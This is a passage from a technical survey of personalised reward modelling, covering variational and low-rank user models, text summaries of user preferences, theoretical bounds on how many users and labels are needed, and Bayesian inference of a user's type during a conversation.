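In Pets, everybody likes texts about birds best and those about rabbits least, but half the users prefer cats to dogs. In the UltraFeedback tests, each user type judges responses by a single criterion. The two-type version uses helpfulness and honesty, and the four-type version uses all four of the dataset's criteria. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types agreed, which makes the advantage over a pooled model larger than it would be on ordinary data.

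Two checks support the method. When all the training data came from one type of user, adding the hidden vector did not reduce accuracy (77.2% for VPL against 77.0% for the pooled model). When the experimenters flipped a quarter of the answers given to the encoder, VPL was still more accurate than the pooled model. When they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user, the two were equally accurate.

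However, the test users belonged to the same types as the training users. In the UltraFeedback tests, the answers given to the encoder also came from a fixed pool of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The experiments show that the encoder can identify a user type it was trained on from answers to familiar questions, which is much easier than inferring the preferences of an unfamiliar type of user.

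### Posterior collapse

Later researchers found much smaller gains. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim trained VPL with Llama 3 models on their own versions of the UltraFeedback tests. With two types, VPL with the smaller model was 62.4% accurate, against 62.3% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 57.0% and 57.1%.

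These numbers show that VPL can fail to personalise at all. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the reward model ignores z and acts like a pooled reward model. The numbers don't directly contradict those from 2024, because the later test contained different pairs. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a pooled model can't do better than 50% on average, but the pooled model in the later test scored 62%.

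The objective can favour collapse. In the running example, knowing the user's type reduces the average log loss on a choice by 0.19, from 0.69 to 0.50. For z to identify one of two equally common types, the KL term must be at least ln 2, or 0.69. If each training item has one choice to predict, then at β = 1 the added KL penalty exceeds the reduction in log loss, and the objective is higher when z carries no information. Identifying the type raises the objective only if β is below about 0.28.

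Kim and Kim used values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so the penalty can't be the main cause of their failures. They propose two other causes. First, a few noisy choices between long texts give little information about a person's taste and are hard for the encoder to compress, so z is mostly noise early in training. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and response and can already predict many choices from the text alone, so it improves fastest without using z. The encoder then no longer affects the predictions, and even a tiny penalty pulls every user's distribution back to the prior. In the recorded training runs, μ drifts to 0 and s to 1, which fits this explanation.

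The evidence for the second cause is stronger. On Pets, the simplest dataset, VPL was 99.7% accurate with a 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.3% accurate with an 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that a stronger reward model makes collapse more likely. The link with sparse data is less clear. When Kim and Kim gave the encoder two to four comparisons per user, 31% of VPL's coordinates responded to the user's data, compared with none when they gave it up to eight. Accuracy stayed at the level of the pooled model in both cases.

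That last result also shows a weakness in the usual test for collapse. A coordinate counts as active if its mean varies across users by more than a small threshold, so 0% active means total collapse. But a coordinate can also vary with something irrelevant, such as the topics of the user's past prompts. In some runs on the two-type test, about 90% of VPL's coordinates were active, yet it predicted choices no better than the pooled model.

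### Swapping the chosen and rejected responses

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) starts from a simple experiment in which Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with the opposite taste. The encoder gave both users the same output when VPL had collapsed, but when VPL had worked, the mean changed sign and the standard deviation stayed the same.

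In the running example, a user who picks the long answer three times has a mean of about −0.9, and a user who picks the short answer three times has a mean of about 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.8 for both, because three choices provide the same amount of evidence in either direction.

SPL trains the encoder to have this symmetry by adding a guidance loss:

L_guide = ½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

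Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The loss is 0 for a perfect mirror image. An encoder that ignores which response the user chose has μ_swap = μ, so its loss is 1. The complete training loss adds λ · L_guide to the negative of VPL's lower bound. The best settings were λ = 0.00001 and η = 0.1.

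The second component allows the belief about z to have more than one peak, which a normal distribution can't. It passes the first draw z₀ through two further steps of the form

z_k = m_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + v_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) · z_{k−1}

where m_k and v_k are small networks that compute a shift and a scale for each coordinate. The vectors c_d and c_s come from an extra encoder output c, computed once for the real user and once for the swapped one: c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap). If c is 5 and c_swap is 1, then c_d = 2 and c_s = 3. Swapping the responses turns c_d into −2 and leaves c_s at 3. The shift therefore depends on the direction of the user's preferences, and the scale on information that has no direction.

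The third component changes how the reward model uses z. VPL concatenates z with the embedding of the response. SPL computes a multiplier and an offset from z and applies them to every coordinate of the embedding. This makes z harder to ignore and lets the reward model reduce z's influence when z is uninformative.

The table compares the methods at β = 0.000003, a setting at which VPL was relatively stable.

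| Test | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | SPL accuracy | VPL active | SPL active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B model | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Two types, 8B model | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Four types, 3B model | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| Four types, 8B model | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

With four user types, VPL collapsed at all three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, while SPL did not collapse at any of them. SPL took less than 2% more computing time than VPL. With two types, however, preventing collapse improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

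It is less clear that the guidance loss is responsible for the improvement. On the four-type test with the 8B model, adding this loss alone to VPL left it fully collapsed, and adding it to the other two components raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.2%. With the 3B model, however, removing it lowered accuracy by three points. The extra steps matter more consistently, and they also rely on the swap. Replacing them with an ordinary version that doesn't separate c_d from c_s lowered accuracy by about two points on both models. The new way of using z helped mainly with noisy data. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, SPL was 61.4% accurate with it and 58.1% without it.

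The symmetry also has a limit, because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and swapping their choices can create a user who prefers errors. The encoder then uses some of its capacity to represent users who don't exist. This doesn't happen in Pets, because the encoder receives only comparisons between cats and dogs, the one question on which its users differ.

### Writing a summary instead of a vector

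People cannot interpret a vector of 1,024 numbers, and only the reward model or policy trained with the vector can use it. Two methods instead use a short text about the user as z.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, call their method PLUS. A language model reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a summary, in most tests of under 50 words. A reward model reads the summary along with the prompt and a new response. Choosing words isn't a smooth operation, so gradients can't pass from the reward model back to the summariser as they do in VPL. PLUS uses reinforcement learning, giving each summary the reward

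log σ(r(x, y_w, summary) − r(x, y_l, summary))

A summary scores well if it helps the reward model predict a choice. Training alternates between improving the summariser and improving the reward model. The table shows accuracy on Nam and colleagues' own versions of the UltraFeedback tests, using a reward model with half a billion parameters.

| What the reward model receives about the user | Two types | Four types |
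|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled model) | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL's vector | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| The past choices themselves | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| A summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| A PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The true type, stated in a sentence | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the summariser. On Pets, an untrained summariser might output that the user likes short facts or playful animals, while the trained one outputs that the user wants to read about cats. The improvement over a pooled model is larger than SPL's, but the data, the models and the number of past choices all differ, so the two methods still need a direct comparison.

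*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) skips the reward model and trains the summariser on the policy's loss. The summariser writes eight candidate summaries for each user. Each summary's score is the negative DPO loss of a language model that reads it, so a summary scores higher when it makes the user's chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Training favours the summaries that score above the average of the eight. The language model that writes the answers stays fixed during this stage, and an optional second stage fine-tunes it.

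ELIX, one of the four benchmarks, tests scientific explanations suited to five levels of education and gives the system four past choices per user. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the method shifts the model towards the user's preferred response. The win rate comes from GPT-4o, which compared each method's answers with the original model's using the user's true description. LoRe and PAL-B both learn vectors, and LoRe shares a few reward components across users.

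| Method | Words or word pieces added to the prompt | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices, fixed model | 3,175 | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Untrained summary, fixed model | 536 | 55.6% | 47.4% |
| POPI summary, fixed model | 53 | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| Past choices, fine-tuned model | 3,175 | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| LoRe, fine-tuned model | 1 | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| PAL-B, fine-tuned model | 1 | 64.8% | 51.7% |
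| POPI summary, fine-tuned model | 53 | 80.1% | 64.0% |

The same summaries also work with other language models. Across eight models that were not used in training, the summaries achieved an average win rate of 70.8% on ELIX. On a role-play benchmark, where past choices reveal little about the user, the average was only 52.6%.

PLUS and POPI reach opposite conclusions about whether to train the summariser and its reader together. In PLUS, a trained summariser with a fixed reward model reached only 53.5% on the two-type test, compared with 69.4% when both were trained. In POPI, when training alternated repeatedly between the two, the summaries grew to about 2,000 word pieces and their win rate with the original model fell to 17%. The results probably differ because an ordinary language model can already follow a description of what somebody wants, while a reward model first has to learn how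 a description affects its scores. Joint training may also produce summaries that only the trained reader can use, which defeats much of the purpose of writing them in words.

### Readability against precision

A readable summary lets users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries, though they haven't tested whether this improves the answers. Readability also creates a privacy risk, because a developer who uses another company's model has to send that company a plain description of the user.

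Written summaries of preferences are less precise than numbers. "Prefers short answers" doesn't distinguish a user who picks them 60% of the time from one who picks them 95% of the time, or show how certain the inference is. VPL's mean and standard deviation can express both. A summary can also be too vague to help. One that PLUS generated for a real user begins "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which would describe almost any user.

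Summarising a user's data in words does lose some information. On a large benchmark of forum discussions, a model fine-tuned with POPI's summaries was 71.1% accurate on users with mixed kinds of data, compared with 74.6% for one that received all the data unsummarised. In the four-type test of PLUS, however, the difficulty was inferring the user's type from two to four past choices, rather than expressing it in words. A single sentence stating the true type gave 70.6%, well above the 62.1% of the learned summaries.

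A high win rate is also inconclusive. GPT-4o's answers to real users won 72% of comparisons when it was given a PLUS summary, but a reward model judged those comparisons. That model was given what the users had said they valued, and it predicted new users' actual choices only 62% of the time.

### What the encoders assume

All of these methods learn from the training users how to interpret choices, so they assume that new users come from the same population. Nam and colleagues tested this assumption by training on users choosing between cats and dogs, then evaluating on users choosing between birds and rabbits. VPL's accuracy fell from 100% to 45%, while PLUS still reached 94%. PLUS's summariser has learned to name the user's favourite animal and can name a new one, whereas VPL has no vector for it.

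This advantage did not carry over to new users in PRISM, a dataset of real participants. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 users. On new conversations with those users, PLUS was 62.9% accurate and a pooled model 59.8%. For 308 people who weren't in the training data, PLUS fell to 59.7% and VPL to 59.1%, while the pooled model reached 62.9%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of its users. Testing only on users from the training data can therefore be misleading about whether a method personalises for new users.

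The methods also need enough informative choices from each person. Training on many users teaches the encoder what a choice usually means, but it can't supply information missing from a person's own choices. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, SPL's accuracy on the four-type test fell from 61.6% to 58.1%. Choices everybody agrees on don't help at all. When a user has answered more questions, a developer can improve on the encoder's first estimate. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts each user's mean for 100 steps to fit that person's answers.

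Finally, the methods assume that a user's choice depends only on the prompt, the responses and z. Suppose somebody wants short answers to work questions and long answers about a hobby. If z records only an overall taste for length, this user looks indifferent. A longer vector could record both tastes, and the topic of the prompt would show which one applies. But if the same person wants short answers only when in a hurry, and the prompt doesn't show that they are, a fixed z can't predict which answer they will choose.

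## Sharing a few reward components across users, and how many users and labels that takes

In VPL, the reward model can combine the hidden user vector with a response in any way that a neural network can express. Low-rank reward models restrict the reward to a weighted sum of k components that all users share, and the hidden user vector is the list of weights. Fitting a new user then means estimating k numbers. The model is also simple enough that theorems can be proved about how many users and labels it needs.

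### A reward with k weights per user

The reward of user i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · φ₁(x, y) + w_i2 · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_ik · φ_k(x, y)

Each component φ_j scores response y to prompt x, and w_ij is the weight that user i gives to that score. The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choices as before. The name comes from linear algebra. A table of rewards with one row per user and one column per response has rank at most k, because every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows.

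Suppose k = 2, with one component for brevity and one for warmth. Response A is short and impersonal, with scores (1, 0), and response B is long and warm, with scores (0, 1). Eva's weights are (1.5, 0.5), so A is worth 1.5 to her and B is worth 0.5, and she picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Finn's weights are (−0.5, 1.5), so A is worth −0.5 to him and B is worth 1.5, and he picks A with probability σ(−2) = 0.12.

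To fit a third user, the developer keeps the components fixed and runs a logistic regression on that user's choices. If the user compared only A with B, the choices would reveal only the difference between the two weights, so the questions must vary brevity and warmth separately.

Sharing components can greatly reduce the number of parameters. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers per response, separate linear rewards for 1,000 users have about 4.1 million parameters in total. Five shared components have 20,480 parameters, and the users' weights add 5,000.

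A model can need fewer components than there are user types. The two types in the running example need one component, with weights of 1.39 and −1.39, and seven independent yes-or-no tastes produce 128 types but need only seven components. This works only if the effects of different tastes on the reward add together. If somebody wants warmth in short answers but not in long ones, the model needs a third component for the combination of warmth and length.

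In papers, these methods appear under the terms reward factorisation, collaborative ranking or prototypes. In latent-MDP terms, the model is a continuous version of a reward-mixing MDP, with each user's weights replacing the user type.

### Why the components have no fixed meaning

We can rotate the components, as we can VPL's hidden vector, without changing any prediction. For example, we can replace brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference, so that neither component measures brevity or warmth alone. Response A then scores (1, 1) and B scores (1, −1). If Eva's weights become (1, 0.5) and Finn's become (0.5, −1), A is still worth 1.5 to Eva and −0.5 to Finn, and B is still worth 0.5 to Eva and 1.5 to Finn.

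In general, for any invertible k × k matrix R,

wᵀφ = (wᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

so the data cannot distinguish the components φ from the components Rφ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, trace a practical problem to this identity. Training can make the components very large and the weights very small, or the reverse, without affecting the fit. Their method, PReF, therefore penalises the squared size of the weights. The penalty settles the scale, but a rotation doesn't change the length of any user's weight vector, so the direction of the components remains arbitrary.

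To interpret the components, Shenfeld and colleagues pick one rotation by convention, ordering the axes by how much variation each explains. They then ask GPT-4 to name each axis from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The names include "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match traits the researchers gave their simulated users.

Some methods require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out most rotations, but it also changes which components the model needs. In the running example, the model can no longer give users weights of opposite sign on a single component, so it needs one component that favours short answers and another that favours long ones. Each user's reward is then a weighted average of the two.

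### What each method shares

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers the response closest to it. For example, someone who wants 60 words prefers a 50-word answer to one of 20 or 120 words. No weight on length alone can express this taste. PAL-A places each user's ideal point at a weighted average of K shared prototypes and measures distance in a learned space. PAL-B makes the prototypes depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product, which gives a weighted sum of the kind described above.

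*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the reward components as a linear function of embeddings from an existing, frozen reward model. The training loss averages over each user's labels before summing across users, so users with many labels do not dominate the loss.

PReF trains a network with k outputs and lets users' weights on them be negative. It initialises training by factorising a matrix of users' labels for response pairs. Without this step, results varied much more between training runs. The factorisation needs several users to label the same pairs, which most public datasets don't provide. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add simulated labels to PRISM, whose real participants each saw different prompts. For a new user, PReF picks the question whose answer is most uncertain given the answers so far. In one test, it needed 15 such questions to match the accuracy of more than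 40 random ones.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also combine shared features with weights for each person.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) introduced P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user rather than separate reward components. It feeds this embedding to the language model with the prompt text. A second embedding comes from any available description of the user. In the cluster version, each learned embedding is a weighted combination of K shared ones. If each user's weight is all on one shared embedding, the users fall into K types.

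| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted for each user |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A | A learned space and K ideal points | K weights that sum to one |
| PAL-B | A learned space and K functions of the prompt | K weights that sum to one |
| LoRe | k components, linear in a frozen embedding | k weights that sum to one |
| PReF | A network with k outputs | k weights of either sign |
| Reward features | A set of features | One weight per feature |
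| P-RLHF | The language model and, in the cluster version, K embeddings | An embedding or K weights |

### Reported accuracy and labels per user

The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. In the first two rows, the pooled model was trained with ordinary DPO.

| Method and test | Labels from each new user | Method | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, Reddit summaries labelled by length | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |
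| P-RLHF, the same summaries | No figure given | 55.3% | 55.4% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries, real annotators | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

PAL's test is easy to personalise. One group of users prefers longer summaries and the other prefers shorter ones, so ten labels are plenty to tell them apart. P-RLHF was 91.0% accurate on its training users, but an embedding learned for one user carries no information about another.

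LoRe used 45 labels from each training user on PersonalLLM, 100 on the Reddit summaries and about four on PRISM. The PRISM result is surprising because four labels give little information about a person's weights, and because PLUS, which writes summaries of users, did worse than a pooled model on new PRISM users. Part of LoRe's gain may come from better shared components rather than from personal weights.

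PersonalLLM suits low-rank models by design. Ten existing reward models score every response, and each simulated user is a random weighting of the ten, so a model with k = 10 can fit every user exactly. However, an independent comparison reversed the result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, LoRe reached only 88.6% on the most diverse new users, against 90.5% for the pooled model. PReF scored 94.4% on training users and 81.1% on new ones, a sign of overfitting. The paper's own method, which also models uncertainty about each user, reached 95.1%. The set-ups must differ, because the unadapted reference model scored 76% on new users in LoRe's test and 59% in the later paper's. Each comparison also came from a paper proposing one of the methods tested, which is a possible source of bias.

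Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits and about 100 labels. The table shows how the results changed with the number of answers from a new user. The text describes these figures as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model ranks the preferred response above the other, but the table's caption calls them win rates.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
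|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF was also tested with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, from which the system estimated their weights, and then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The reward components came from simulated users, so the result suggests that some tastes carry over from simulation to people. The study did not include a pooled reward model for comparison, so some of the gain might have come from reward-guided rewriting in general rather than from personalisation.

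Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared four of the methods on recommendation texts, using comparisons built from up to eight past interactions per user. Each method picked one of 64 candidate texts, which was scored by its word overlap with what the user had written. VPL did better than PAL, PReF and LoRe on all three datasets. On Amazon reviews, VPL scored 0.263, PAL and PReF 0.260, and LoRe 0.250. A small ranking model that read the user's profile and had no preference labels scored 0.264. On this evidence, a weighted sum is not reliably better than a flexible encoder when labels are scarce.

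### How error falls with users and with labels

Park and colleagues prove bounds for N users who each label N_p comparisons. Their algorithm starts from an embedding of d numbers and uses maximum likelihood to jointly fit a shared map from these to k components and each user's weights on those components. It then picks the policy for each user that maximises the worst-case result over all rewards consistent with the data.

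The theorem limits the reward that a user loses compared with a target policy, such as the best one for that user. If the shared map is linear, and we leave out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the loss is at most

C · k · √((1 + d/N) / N_p)

The factor C measures coverage. The d/N inside the root comes from learning the components, which the users share. The 1 comes from learning one user's weights, and other users' labels don't help with that.

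If d = 4,096, the factor √(1 + d/N) is 6.5 with 100 users, 2.3 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000, and it can't fall below 1. Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 nearly halves the bound, but adding more users after that hardly lowers it. Quadrupling the labels per user halves the bound at any number of users. Park and colleagues also prove that, for single-turn problems, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(k/N_p), however many users there are. A new user who supplies N_p labels gets nearly the same guarantee as the training users.

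The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- **Realisability.** Every user's true reward is a weighted sum of k components that the model can represent.
- **Diverse users.** The users' weights spread over all k directions. Formally, the k-th singular value of the k × N table of weights, squared, is at least of order N/k. If no user cares about a component, no label can reveal it.
- **Uniqueness up to rotation.** Two sets of components that give almost the same rewards for diverse users must be almost the same set, apart from a rotation. Park and colleagues show that this holds for linear maps with suitable data.
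- **Enough varied comparisons.** The sample must be large enough for the observed spread of component scores to come within 10% of the true spread. For linear maps, this takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d.
- **Coverage.** The labelled comparisons must resemble the responses that the target policy would give. If they contain no warm answers, C can be very large for a user who wants warmth.

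The bound describes how the loss changes with more data, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, because the size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate from choices.

Park and colleagues also analyse fitting K clusters of users instead of individual weights. One term in the resulting bound falls only with the fourth root of N_p, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Another term remains because users in the same cluster differ. Using more clusters reduces this second term but leaves fewer labels for each cluster.

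### When k components are only an approximation

Real users may not share exactly k reward components. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and bounds how much the results can worsen when it is false. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its frozen weights. The paper's method, P-ShareLoRA, adds B · W_i for user i, where B is a d₁ × k matrix shared by all users and W_i is the user's own k × d₂ matrix.

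Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss for user i is at most

√( k(d₁ + N·d₂)/(N · N_p · ν) + k·d₂/N_p + √(Σ_tail/N)/ν + b_i )

Here ν is the squared k-th singular value of all the users' true changes, divided by N. It measures how strongly the population uses the weakest of the k shared directions. Σ_tail adds up everything in the true changes that lies outside those directions, and b_i is user i's part.

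More labels per user shrink the first two terms, and more users shrink only the d₁ part of the first. No amount of data removes the last two. Σ_tail is a sum over users, so dividing it by N gives an average that does not change when similar users join. If k shared directions describe everybody exactly, the last two terms are zero, and for d₂ = 1 the number of labels needed is similar to that of Park and colleagues. With a larger d₂, each user has k·d₂ personal numbers to estimate instead of k.

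The bound still assumes that rewards change smoothly with the model's parameters, that the model class contains every true reward, and that there are enough comparisons to estimate how far apart two reward functions are.

The two papers use the word "diversity" in opposite ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a large ν as low diversity, because the users' differences lie along a few main directions. Park and colleagues require the corresponding singular value to be large and call this diversity. But both bounds are better when users differ a lot along k directions and very little along any others.

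The experiment used far more data than a new user could supply. Five Reddit annotators contributed 5,373 labels each. With Llama 3, the method correctly predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best alternative. With GPT-J, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

A developer who knows relevant facts about users can apply the low-rank idea without a hidden variable. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as uᵀΘφ(x, y), where u lists d_u observed features such as age and education, φ(x, y) is an embedding of length d, and the matrix Θ has rank k. With n labels in total, the loss falls as √((d_u + d)·k/n). The model can make predictions for users who have given no labels, but it misses tastes that the features don't predict.

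### The user-diversity condition

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that a form of user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for efficient personalisation. The setting is narrower than this summary suggests:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users. In each round a random user arrives with a random prompt, sees K responses and picks one. The system knows who the user is.
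- Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, and the learner knows a class of models that contains the true one. The class is closed and bounded, and rewards vary continuously.
- For every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed gap.
- Regret depends only on the response that the learned reward ranks first, not on the more random responses that the system shows while learning.

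The users' weights must make any mistake about the components detectable from their choices if it would change which response is best for someone. Weights that span all k directions meet this condition, but a smaller span can also be enough, because mistakes that never change a best response don't need to be detectable.

A greedy learner refits the model after every choice and favours responses that currently look good. If the condition holds, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang proves that if the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a fixed dataset, the number of labels needed for an expected regret of ε grows only as log(1/ε), whereas Park and colleagues' bound implies growth of 1/ε². The rates differ because, with a fixed gap, the top response is exactly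 right once the estimated rewards are accurate enough.

The background conditions appear to rule out the case that the necessity half describes. If diversity failed, the class would contain pairs of models with almost the same user weights, whose components differ only in ways that hardly affect any user's reward. Every user's rewards would then be almost identical under both models. Given the fixed gap, the best response would be the same, so confusing the two models would not lead to worse responses. But diversity fails only if the confusion does lead to worse responses. The logarithmic lower bound therefore seems to need a weaker gap condition before it applies to any case. This would also explain why diversity isn't among the assumptions of the theorem for fixed datasets, although the abstract presents it as necessary there too.

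The gap is a strong assumption for chatbots, since changing one word often gives an equally good answer. Kang suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties. In the online simulation, with ten users and ten components, regret built up mostly in the early rounds and then flattened, as predicted. The simulated users satisfied the diversity condition, so the simulation does not test what happens without it.

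### A population where nearly everyone agrees

In an example with 1,000 users and the same two components, brevity and warmth, every user gives brevity a weight of 1. The weight on warmth is 0 for 990 users, 1 for five, and −1 for the other five.

Realisability holds, because two components describe everybody exactly. Diversity nearly fails, because the squared second singular value of the weight table is 10, while Park and colleagues require it to be on the order of N/k = 500. Only ten people's choices depend on warmth, so ν is 0.01 in the bound for P-ShareLoRA with d₂ = 1, and learning the shared directions is as hard as if there were only ten users.

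Setting k = 1 restores diversity, because everybody cares about brevity. The taste for warmth then becomes part of the error that data can't remove. b_i is 0 for 990 users and 1 for the other ten. The developer can accept this error or recruit more people who care about warmth, but adding more users like the 990 won't help.

Coverage depends on which responses people compare. If developers collect comparisons only between answers in the majority's favourite style, C may be small for the 990 and very large for the ten. Whether the uniqueness and varied-comparison requirements hold depends on the model class and the responses, so agreement among users doesn't directly violate them.

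When d₂ > 1, agreement among users need not hurt P-ShareLoRA. If all users need the same change to the model, and that change has rank k or more, a single user's labels already involve all k directions. But if training starts from a good pooled model, each user's change is only their departure from the average. When users agree, these changes are close to zero and so is ν, which makes the bound useless even though there is almost nothing left to learn.

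Kang's condition still holds when users agree. If all 1,000 users gave warmth a weight of 0, their weights would no longer span both directions, but a wrong warmth component would never change any user's best response. But the guarantee covers only those users. A new user who cared about warmth would need a component that the system had no way to learn.

Personal weights can make predictions worse when users have the same preferences. Suppose every user picks the short answer with probability 0.8. A pooled model predicts "short" and is right 80% of the time. If the developer predicts each user's more frequent pick from three earlier choices, the prediction is "long" for 10.4% of users, and average accuracy falls to 73.8%.

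PersonalLLM's "near-uniform" population comes closest to this case, although its users are less alike than the name implies. The squares of a typical user's ten reward-model weights add up to about 0.55, compared with 0.1 for equal weights and 1 if a single reward model had all the weight. The pooled model is still about 93 to 95% accurate, probably because each comparison pairs a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and the ten reward models mostly agree on such pairs. In the test by Bose and colleagues, LoRe's advantage on new users was 6.9 points in the most diverse population and 3.0 in this one. In the later comparison, the pooled model scored 94.6% on new users, ahead of PAL at 92.8%, LoRe at 92.5%, VPL at 91.5% and PReF at 90.4%.

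A developer can limit this loss with partial pooling, which starts from the population's average weights. Chen and colleagues suggest using such an average for users with no labels. PReF's penalty instead pulls weights towards zero, which means indifference, even when everybody shares a clear preference. The held-out test for choosing M also works for k. If it includes k = 0, it shows whether the population disagrees enough to justify personal weights.

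## Inferring a new user's type during a conversation

A fitted model gives the mixing weights and, for each user type, the probability of every choice or reply, but it does not identify a new user's type. The system has to infer the type from the conversation. While it is still uncertain of the type, it also has to decide whether to ask a question, what to ask, and how to answer.

### Deriving the belief update

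Suppose that after t turns the system has taken actions a₁, …, a_t and observed replies o₁, …, o_t. Write h_t for this history. If the user is of type m, the probability of the history is a product with two factors per turn:

P(h_t | m) = Πⱼ π(aⱼ | hⱼ₋₁) · P_m(oⱼ | hⱼ₋₁, aⱼ)

The policy π sets the probability of each action, and the user's type sets the probability of each reply. Bayes' rule then weights each type by how common it is:

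b_t(m) = w_m · P(h_t | m) / Σₖ wₖ · P(h_t | k)

The system picks its actions without seeing the type, so the factors π(aⱼ | hⱼ₋₁) are the same for every m and cancel. What remains is the latent-MDP update, with the user's reply in place of the next state and reward:

b_t(m) = b_{t−1}(m) · P_m(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_t) / Σₖ b_{t−1}(k) · P_k(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_t)

Only the user's replies move the belief. The system's own words are no evidence about the user, however often it brings up brevity.

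With two types, it is easier to track the odds of type 1 against type 2. In the running example, a short pick multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a long pick divides them by 4.

| User's pick | Odds of type 1 | Belief in type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Short | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Short | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Long | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |

The order of the picks makes no difference. All that counts is how many more short answers than long ones the user has picked.

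The mixing weights matter most at the start of a conversation. If only 10% of users were type 1, picking the short answer once would raise the belief that the user is type 1 from 0.1 to 0.31, and picking it again would raise it to 0.64. The system should therefore still give the user long answers after the first pick.

The expected belief after the user's next pick equals the current belief. At a belief of 0.8, the next pick is short with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.94, and long with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.8. Developers can use this to check the fitted model, because a predictable drift in beliefs suggests an error in it.

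Overconfident fitted probabilities also make the update overconfident. If the fitted probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 but the true ones were 0.8 and 0.2, two short picks would give a belief of 0.99 instead of 0.94.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the system gives one answer, which scores 1 if it suits the user's type and 0 otherwise. Before answering, the system can ask the user to choose between a short and a long sample, but each such question subtracts 0.1 from the score to account for the user's time and patience.

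Answering at once is worth 0.5. Asking one question and following the user's pick is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Asking three questions and following the majority identifies the type with probability 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896, so it is worth 0.896 − 0.3 ≈ 0.6.

A second question adds nothing by itself. After the user picks the short answer once, the belief is 0.8, and the next pick either raises it to 0.94 or returns it to 0.5. In both cases the short answer is at least as good as the long one, so the system would give the short answer whatever the user picked. A question has value only if some reply to it, perhaps together with later replies, would change what the system does.

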